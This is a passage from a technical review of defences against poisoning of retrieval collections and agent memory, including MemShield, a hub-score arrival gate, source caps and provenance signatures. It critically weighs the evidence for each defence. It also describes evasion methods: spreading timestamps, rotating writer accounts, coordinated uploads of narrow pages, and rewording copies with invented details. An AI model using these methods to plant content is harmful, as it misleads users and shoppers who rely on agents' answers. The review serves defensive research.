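| Type of text | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Invented endorsements by authorities | 100% |
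| Invented popularity | 100% |
| Invented quotations | 70% |
| Exaggerated specifications | 31% |
| Gentle mixture of several devices | 26% |
| Text stuffed with search terms | 25% |
| Optimised strings from another attack | 22% |
| Added citations | 13% |
| Made-up statistics | 3% |
| Confident tone | 2% |
| List of every possible use and user | 1% |

Most of these texts were much weaker than CORE's. Rewrites with quotations, citations, statistics or a confident tone put the target in the top three for 7% to 8% of searches, about the same as with no attack. They were weak partly because, unlike CORE's texts, they had not been revised repeatedly against the ranking model. Yu and colleagues also did not test a seller who knew the five criteria and revised the text to avoid them. The same model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the CORE texts, ranked the products and judged the listings, which may have made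 detection easier. A stronger model from the same company agreed with 98.9% of its decisions on 720 texts.

The honest texts in the test were product descriptions and web passages, not customer reviews. An honest review that tells the story of three dead batteries and recommends another brand uses two of the five devices, so the false-positive rate could be higher in a feed of reviews. Like CoordGuard, SCI-Defense can't restore complaints that a ranking program left out.

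### Checking who wrote a memory, and when

*MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026) protects an agent's long-term memory, the notes it saves in one session and retrieves in later ones. A planted note can mislead the agent every time a related question comes up. The system checks records of where each note came from before it looks at the wording.

Each memory carries the name of its writer, the time of writing and a tag for the context, such as a session. When the agent retrieves k memories, a program calculates three numbers:

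time burst = pairs written close together / all pairs

writer overlap = 1 − (number of different writers / k)

context overlap = largest number sharing one tag / k

In Deshmukh and colleagues' example, an agent retrieves four memories to answer whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich. One writer had planted three of them within four seconds, in the same session, and the fourth came from an encyclopedia. Three of the six pairs are close in time, which gives 0.50. The four memories have two writers, which also gives 0.50, and three memories share a tag, which gives 0.75. A formula fitted in advance combines these into a score of 0.91. Only 5% of clean batches exceed the threshold of 0.78, and this batch does, so the program flags it without using a language model.

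If the score is below the threshold, an LLM judge estimates the probability that each memory is malicious, and the program compares the highest estimate with a second threshold. In the algorithm, the judge reads every batch that the first check has not flagged, although Deshmukh and colleagues say it handles borderline batches.

They set the judge's threshold by split-conformal calibration, a method that uses the scores of known clean examples to limit false alarms. Suppose the judge scores 30 clean batches and the developer puts the threshold at the second-highest result. A new clean batch triggers an alarm only if it ranks first or second among all 31. If it comes from the same source as the others, every rank is equally likely, so the chance is 2/31, or about 6.5%. The general bound for N clean batches and a target rate α is

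false-positive rate ≤ α + 1/(N + 1)

With α = 0.05, the bound is about 8.2% for N = 30 and about 5.5% for N = 200. It holds however accurate the judge is, but it requires later clean batches to resemble the ones used for calibration. It is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular installation can exceed it.

The bound also covers only the judge. The metadata check adds false alarms at a rate of about 5% by design, so the combined rate could reach about 13%. Deshmukh and Das say in the abstract that the whole system stays within the 8.2% bound, but the workshop presentation gives a measured rate of 9.6%. The rate was above 10% in 23 of the 48 combinations of model, retriever and dataset. Each combination had only 30 clean batches, so one extra false alarm raised its rate by more than three points.

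On average, the judge alone detected 38% of poisoned batches, the metadata check alone detected 99%, and the two together also detected 99%. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the estimates were close to 1 even for clean memories, so the calibration set the threshold at 1 and the judge detected nothing.

MemShield used 67.8% fewer judge calls than a system that judges every memory. The saving was this large because two thirds of the test batches were poisoned and the metadata check caught nearly all of them before they reached the judge. If only one batch in 100 were poisoned, the saving would be about 6%. Since the judge added almost nothing to detection, a developer could reasonably leave it out.

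An attacker who knows the three signs MemShield checks for can avoid them. Detection fell to 87% when the attacker spread out the times, to 73% when they changed writers, and to 47% when they avoided all three signs. MemShield is not meant to catch a single planted memory, because it relies on links between entries.

Legitimate memories can show the same signs. If a user saves four notes about vacuum cleaners in one evening, the notes share one writer, one session and one burst, and they score higher on all three measures than the planted batch in the example. The tests may not show how often this happens, because they used question sets and a code collection instead of real agent memories, and Deshmukh and colleagues presumably had to assign the writers and times themselves.

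### Whether more sources persuade more

An attacker who changes writers is harder to detect, and the posts may become more persuasive if a model takes several writers for independent witnesses. Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, tested this on a simulated social platform. Twelve agents with different personas wrote short posts about a platform policy, such as whether to label AI-generated content, and voted on one another's posts. They did this for six rounds, and in each round they updated their opinions on a scale from −3 to +3.

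One condition had a single hostile account arguing for one side, and another had four hostile accounts making the same argument in their own words. From the second round on, every agent in both conditions received one hostile post and four ordinary ones. Twelve agents and five rounds give 60 views of hostile posts per trial, so greater reach could not explain any difference between the conditions. The study also included two conditions with no attacker, for a total of 448 trials on seven open-weight models.

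Four accounts had no reliable advantage over one. In the four smaller models, four accounts moved opinions 0.057 points further than one account did (95% interval −0.009 to 0.125). In the three larger models, they moved opinions 0.040 points less (−0.113 to 0.035). A difference of 0.057 points equals one agent in twelve moving by about two thirds of a step. The data therefore rule out a large advantage in this setting but not a small one. The clearest effect in the study, unrelated to the attackers, was that agents that read one another's posts ended up writing slightly more alike than agents that read none.

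However, no agent ever had two hostile posts in the same feed. The experiment shows what happens when different accounts deliver a message over several rounds, but an agent that retrieves five passages at once may see three sources agreeing. The reported results also don't compare either attack with an attack-free feed, so it's possible that one account barely moved the agents and left little effect for four accounts to improve on.

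Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, put the agreeing reports in a single prompt. They asked four models to judge 80 false claims about invented people, so the models could not rely on prior knowledge. The three copies differed only in the outlet's name. The table shows the share of false claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies, three outlets |
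|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 0% | 71% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 62% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 61% | 76% |

When the number of reports was fixed at three, extra outlets made a large difference to the two small models. The increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro could be due to chance, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any claim after one report. So the peer-voted study's result does not hold for every model and arrangement.

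Repetition can also sway a model when no source is named. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, let six small models answer questions, then inserted six lines that all gave the same wrong answer. The models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers when the lines named no speaker and 57.4% when each line had a label such as "Person 1". The figure was 79.4% when the lines were attributed to a panel of experts, and 10.3% when Hu and Qu only asked the models to check their answers.

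Only some models benefit from being told where the items came from. When Metales and colleagues added a note that the three copies were reprints of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims, but phi4 still accepted 82% and Llama 74%. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), telling models to consider the credibility of sources weakened the effect of repetition but did not fully restore their original preferences among sources.

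### Limiting the number of items per source

A cap per source limits each writer or website to a fixed number of items in the feed. None of these studies tested a cap on writers, so its likely effects can only be inferred.

If one rival account wrote four of the five reviews an agent retrieves, a cap of one review per account would remove three of them and make room for reviews by other customers. This should help mainly because the agent reads less of the rival's material. In Usman's June experiment, Llama returned almost to its usual recommendation when two of the five posts were hostile instead of all five, and the peer-voted study found no reliable effect of the number of accounts once exposure was equal. A cap of one would leave much of the danger where the attacker needs only one false passage, as in many of Dahal and Xiong's trials.

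An attacker can get around the cap by using more accounts. To fill three of five places, a seller needs two accounts if the cap is two and three if it is one. The agent then reads as much hostile material as before, and the cap has only made the attacker open more accounts. The cap could even make matters worse for models like Llama 3.2 and phi4, which were swayed far more easily by the same three reports when they came from three outlets. Nobody has tested whether a cap has this effect.

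In the closest test, Metales and colleagues filtered copied news. Their program groups reports that seem to derive from one another and passes on only one from each group. They inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and ran the program with two small models.

| Model | False claims accepted, no rule | Copies | Rewritten copies | Rewritten, with invented details | True claims lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
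| phi4 | 57–67% | 9% | 14% | 34% | 2.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 | 56–62% | 7% | 9% | 25% | 10 points |

Comparing the text alone would not have achieved this. In a separate test, text comparison linked none of 200 articles to the versions reworded by three language models. The program therefore also checks whether a later report names people, places or organisations that the earlier one did not. Invented details get around part of this check, and the rule cannot detect accounts that coordinate without copying one another, a problem Metales and colleagues leave open.

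Different names don't reliably indicate independent sources, even when nobody is attacking. In a sample of 200,000 news articles, Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% had a near-copy from another outlet. They labelled 150 of the matching pairs, and in 92 of them the two outlets had used the same news agency or belonged to the same owner. A limit of one item per name would count each of those pairs as two sources. It would also admit three items from a seller with three accounts, but only one from a consumer magazine that had tested the vacuum cleaner's battery three times.

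## Filtering documents as they enter a collection

Most of the filters described so far run every time an agent retrieves something. A check on arrival examines each document once, before any agent can read it, so the computation it needs doesn't grow with the number of questions. A periodic scan, by contrast, can't stop an agent from reading a document before the scan runs. This limits even the scanner described in *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026), which found every attack document in one test while raising alerts on 0.4% of the items.

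In *When Global Gating Is Enough* (2026), Pathak and Sharma proposed a check that takes about a millisecond for each document entering the collection. In *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026), the same researchers defeated this check with coordinated uploads and argued that no other filter on arrival could stop such uploads either.

### Counting the questions a document would answer

Their gate checks for hubs, which are documents that a retriever returns for many unrelated questions. A seller who can create a hub can influence many answers with a single upload.

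The developer keeps a list of M test queries. For each query qⱼ, a program records τⱼ, the similarity of the document currently in last place in the top-k. A new document d would enter those results if its own similarity to qⱼ were higher. Its hub score is the share of test queries for which this happens:

h(d) = (number of test queries with sim(d, qⱼ) > τⱼ) / M

The gate admits the document if the score is below a limit θ, and otherwise holds it back for review. Suppose a shop has six test queries, its agent reads the top five documents for each, and the gate holds back any document that would enter the top five for three or more queries. The similarities in this example are invented.

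| Test query | Similarity to beat | Broad page | Narrow page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best vacuum cleaner for carpets | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Quietest vacuum cleaner | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| How to clean the filter | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Vacuum cleaners under $200 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Replacing the battery | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Returning a faulty machine | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.52 |

The broad page touches on everything the shop sells and would enter the results for four queries, so the gate holds it back. The gate admits the narrow page, which is about one model's battery and would enter the results for only one query.

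Pathak and Sharma tested the gate on 100,000 documents with 5,571 test queries. They set the limit at about four queries so that the gate would hold back 1% of ordinary documents. It caught all 24 of the broadest attack documents and an average of 91% of a harder set that existed as actual text. It held back 1.1% of honest overview passages, but 86% of the 1,000 documents that real queries retrieved most often. At the 1.2% rate they measured on random documents, the gate would hold back about 1,200 of the 100,000, and roughly 860 of those would be among the 1,000 most retrieved.

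The test queries also have to keep up with new subjects. When customers start asking about a new vacuum cleaner, the list contains no queries about it, and even a page that dominates the subject gets a low count. Pathak (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Redundancy*, derived a minimum for the number of questions such a page reaches before the gate can reject it:

m + ⌈(t − c) / r⌉

Here m is the number of questions needed to notice the new subject, t is the count at which the gate rejects a document, c is the page's initial count, and r is the most each new test query can add to that count. With m = 5, t = 14, c = 0 and r = 1, the page reaches at least 19 questions. Faster computers can't reduce this number, because the new test queries come from questions that people have already asked.

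### Ten documents for one question

The gate limits how many questions each document can reach. Because it checks documents separately, a seller can still get several of them into the results for one question. If the seller uploads five narrow pages about the battery's warranty, each may enter the results for only one test query, so the gate admits all five. A customer's agent that asks about the warranty then receives five planted pages.

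Pathak and Sharma excluded coordinated uploads from their first study but later tested ten documents per target question. These documents took an average of 9.96 of the ten retrieved places in an exact search, and 9.9 in the faster, approximate index that working systems use. They then ran the whole process with documents in ordinary prose and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The gate admitted all ten documents, which filled all ten places, and the model gave the planted claim for 88% of targets, compared with 0% without the planted documents.

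The claim was a meaningless code, so the rate without an attack was bound to be zero. A more capable model might have rejected such an odd answer, but a plausible false claim might have fooled Qwen more often. Voting among passages would not have helped, because it works only when the planted passages are in the minority.

An obvious fix is to examine uploads in groups. Pathak and Sharma added one check for documents that are too similar to one another and another for documents that would answer the same test queries. The similarity check caught the simplest version of the attack every time. When the attacker adapted to both checks, the average number of planted documents that got through and reached the top ten fell to 4.5, and it stayed there even when the researchers let the checks flag 10% of honest uploads on a single topic.

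The average of 4.5 depends heavily on the setting. It rose to 7.8 on a second collection made up of general web text. When the researchers rebuilt the test for five embedding models, the averages ranged from 7.6 to 9.3, and the model behind the original 4.5 now gave 8.8. Large systems also tend to spread a collection over several machines. If each machine checks only its own arrivals and receives only one of the ten documents, neither group check can detect them.

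The 88% figure comes from the easier test, in which the documents had to pass only the single-document gate. Pathak and Sharma did not measure how often the model repeated the claim when group checks were also running. With those checks, about five genuine passages would have remained in the top ten on the first collection, which might have changed some answers. However, other experiments have found that one or two planted passages often suffice.

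### The argument that no such filter can work

Pathak and Sharma go further and argue that better group checks would fail too. Their argument has four premises.

1. The filter's only information is the embeddings of the documents that arrive together, plus the test queries. The attacker's target question is not part of it, because nobody has asked that question yet.
2. A legitimate upload can supply the same information. If a manufacturer adds ten pages about a new battery, the pages resemble one another and few test queries concern their subject. Ten planted pages about the battery can share both properties.
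3. A rule has to treat identical inputs alike. If it decides partly at random, it must give them the same chance of rejection.
4. The attacker can choose the kind of upload that looks most like a legitimate one.

The second premise is plausible because embeddings mainly record what a text is about. In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) changed a tax deduction in a passage from $15,000 to $65,000, and the two versions still had a similarity of 0.9998, where 1 means identical. The filter might therefore treat a page that promises a five-year warranty almost the same as one that promises a two-year warranty.

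If attacks and legitimate uploads produced exactly the same inputs equally often, any rule would reject the same share of each. Usually they will differ a little. Let A be the probability distribution of inputs from attacks and B that of inputs from legitimate uploads. The total variation distance TV(A, B) is the largest difference between the probabilities that A and B give to any one set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The inputs that a filter rejects form one such set, so

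detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(A, B)

If the distance is 0.05, a filter that rejects 1% of legitimate uploads can catch at most 6% of attacks. The attacker tries to make the distance as small as possible. If it gets close to zero, no rule that uses only this information can catch most attacks without also rejecting most similar legitimate uploads.

This is Proposition 1 of the paper, and the inequality is correct. But it holds for any two kinds of upload, including ones that are easy to tell apart, so it doesn't show that the distance is small in practice. Pathak and Sharma tested this by training a classifier on thousands of attacks and legitimate uploads, using every measurement of the embeddings and test queries that they thought a group check could use. At a 1% false-positive rate, the classifier caught 4.2% of attacks. It also flagged 3.8% of the legitimate uploads that most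 resembled them, so it was hardly better than guessing at telling the two apart.

Those look-alikes are the weak point of the evidence. Pathak and Sharma made them by moving the embeddings of real single-topic document groups to positions like those of the attacks. When they left the real groups in their natural positions, the classifier separated them perfectly from the attacks, even for niche topics that few test queries covered. The 4.2% therefore shows what happens if legitimate uploads land where the attacks do, but not how often they land there. That might happen rarely in a company handbook that seldom changes and every day in a news archive.

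A classifier's failure is also weaker evidence than a proof. Success would have shown that the two distributions differ by at least a certain amount, but the classifier may have failed only because it missed a difference. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that a slightly better group check would solve the problem, but it does not establish the "fundamental limit" in the paper's title for real collections.

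### What Proposition 1 leaves out

The proposition assumes that the filter uses only embeddings and test queries, that attacks and legitimate uploads contain the same number of documents, and that nothing else except chance affects the filter's decision. Pathak and Sharma claim in the abstract that coordinated uploads defeat every filter applied on arrival, but the proof doesn't cover filters that examine the documents' text. They tested only one such filter, which measured perplexity, and it flagged none of the planted documents because they were as fluent as legitimate ones. A person who read ten new pages that all gave the same meaningless code as the correct answer would probably have noticed.

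Patil's RAGShield extracts amounts of money and percentages from arriving documents and compares them with the same figures elsewhere in the collection. In a test on US tax publications, it stopped all 430 altered figures, but Patil altered only figures that appeared in at least two places. RAGShield marks a figure as unverified if too few other sources contain it, and a document on a niche topic is likely to have many such figures. Detection fell to 69% when Patil wrote figures in unusual ways to evade the program.

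Filters not covered by the proof can also fail when the attack changes. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, tested a detector that looks for repetition within a passage and measures how far the passage is from existing documents. It caught 125 of 128 planted passages of the kind its designers had prepared for, but only 4 of 64 of another kind. It also rejected 65 of 320 clean passages.

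Pathak and Sharma assume an attacker who knows the embedding model, the test queries and the gate's limit. They say this makes their claims conservative, since a weaker attacker would face a harder task. But it inflates their estimates of how well an attack works, because a seller without that knowledge would probably get fewer documents past the group checks. Keeping the test queries secret or changing them often might therefore help, although nobody has tested this. It would help less with the single-document gate, which admitted a document aimed directly at one question for 50.6% of the 10,200 queries they tried.

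### Waiting to see who asks

The filter on arrival has no information about which questions people ask or which documents those questions retrieve. Pathak and Sharma built a second detector that does, because it runs at retrieval. It measures how many of the top ten documents arrived recently and how many different queries retrieve the same group of new documents. For example, customers might ask about a new battery's price, its running time and how to fit it. The manufacturer's pages would turn up for all of these questions, while ten pages aimed at one question would turn up for few others.

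The test used 300 attacks and 300 legitimate new uploads. At a 1% false-positive rate, the defence caught all 300 attacks and flagged none of the 714 ordinary queries that retrieved the legitimate new material. The conditions were favourable. Each attack concerned a single question that was otherwise rarely asked, the planted documents still counted as recent, and nobody had tampered with the record of queries.

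Pathak and Sharma did not test the demand detector against an adaptive attacker. They acknowledge that such an attacker might choose a popular question, spread the documents over several questions, wait until they no longer count as new, or send fake queries to simulate demand. Their comparison of 100% with 4.2% is uneven because the attacker who defeated the arrival filter knew how it worked, whereas the demand detector caught attacks designed to get past a different defence.

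Legitimate pages with a small audience can also look like an attack. If one customer asks about recycling the battery in a particular town, ten new pages on that subject may have no other readers. The 714 ordinary queries average only about 2.4 per legitimate upload, so the margin between an attack and an honest upload may have been thin. The detector also needs time, because planted and legitimate pages have both had just one query when the first customer asks about a new subject.

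Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, had less success with a related method, which compares how often sensitive and ordinary queries retrieve a document. The method found 66.7% of planted documents in a Wikipedia collection but 16.7% in a collection of computer security questions. Thornton allowed a false-positive rate of only 0.01%, which may explain many of the misses but not the difference between the two collections.

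### Signatures and lists of approved documents

Pathak and Sharma also assume that the collection does not check who uploads documents, so the ten planted documents can come from ten accounts. Provenance is a record of where a document came from and who has changed it. A rule that checks provenance signatures can treat two uploads differently if their signatures differ, even when their embeddings are identical. Proposition 1 therefore doesn't apply to such a rule, or to the writer and time signals that MemShield uses.

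*AI Data Security*, joint government guidance hosted by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, recommends digital signatures and provenance tracking. Somebody then has to approve sources, issue and protect their signing keys, and register every update. Pathak and Sharma calculated that a gate that admits only trusted sources would keep its false-positive rate to 1% only if 99% of honest sources were already on the trusted list. Such coverage is realistic for a company's own manuals but not for customer reviews.

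In a master's thesis on UK building regulations, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, He (2026) listed the digital fingerprints of official documents and blocked text from any document whose fingerprint was not on the list. An attack had produced the attacker's value in 15.7% of 216 answers, and the filter reduced this to 2.3%. The share of correct answers to the same questions rose from 42% to 86%. The filter did not judge whether any document was true. It did not measurably worsen answers to clean questions, because every document those questions needed was on the list.

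The thesis then tested a genuine amendment that nobody had registered. The filter withheld its text, yet the system answered 17 of 20 questions about it correctly, compared with 16 when the amendment was on the list. The system, LightRAG, also builds a network of short descriptions from its documents, and the filter did not check those, so the amendment's wording still reached the model, as did some of the planted claims. Filtering the descriptions too would probably stop more attacks, but it would also hide unregistered amendments, and the system answered only 3 of the 20 questions correctly when the amendment was absent altogether. An organisation that relies on such a list therefore has to register genuine updates promptly.

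Checking new documents takes time, so the developer has to decide whether agents can read them before the check finishes. Xu and colleagues compared the options when the checker had fallen behind, using a checker that made no mistakes. When unchecked documents stayed readable with no time limit, the median number of retrievals of planted documents was 34. It fell to 7 when the system hid any document still unchecked after one second, and to zero when every document had to pass the check first. Requiring the check first delayed clean documents by 6.3 seconds. The one-second rule made them available almost at once, but then hid all of them until the checker caught up, typically for about five seconds. These delays could last days if people had to do the checking.

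A signature also shows only who approved a document. Patil points out that an employee with a valid signing key can alter a figure and sign the result, and a system that checks only signatures will accept it. If a shop signed only reviews that follow a recorded purchase, a seller would have to buy ten vacuum cleaners to post ten fake reviews, but all ten reviews would carry valid signatures.
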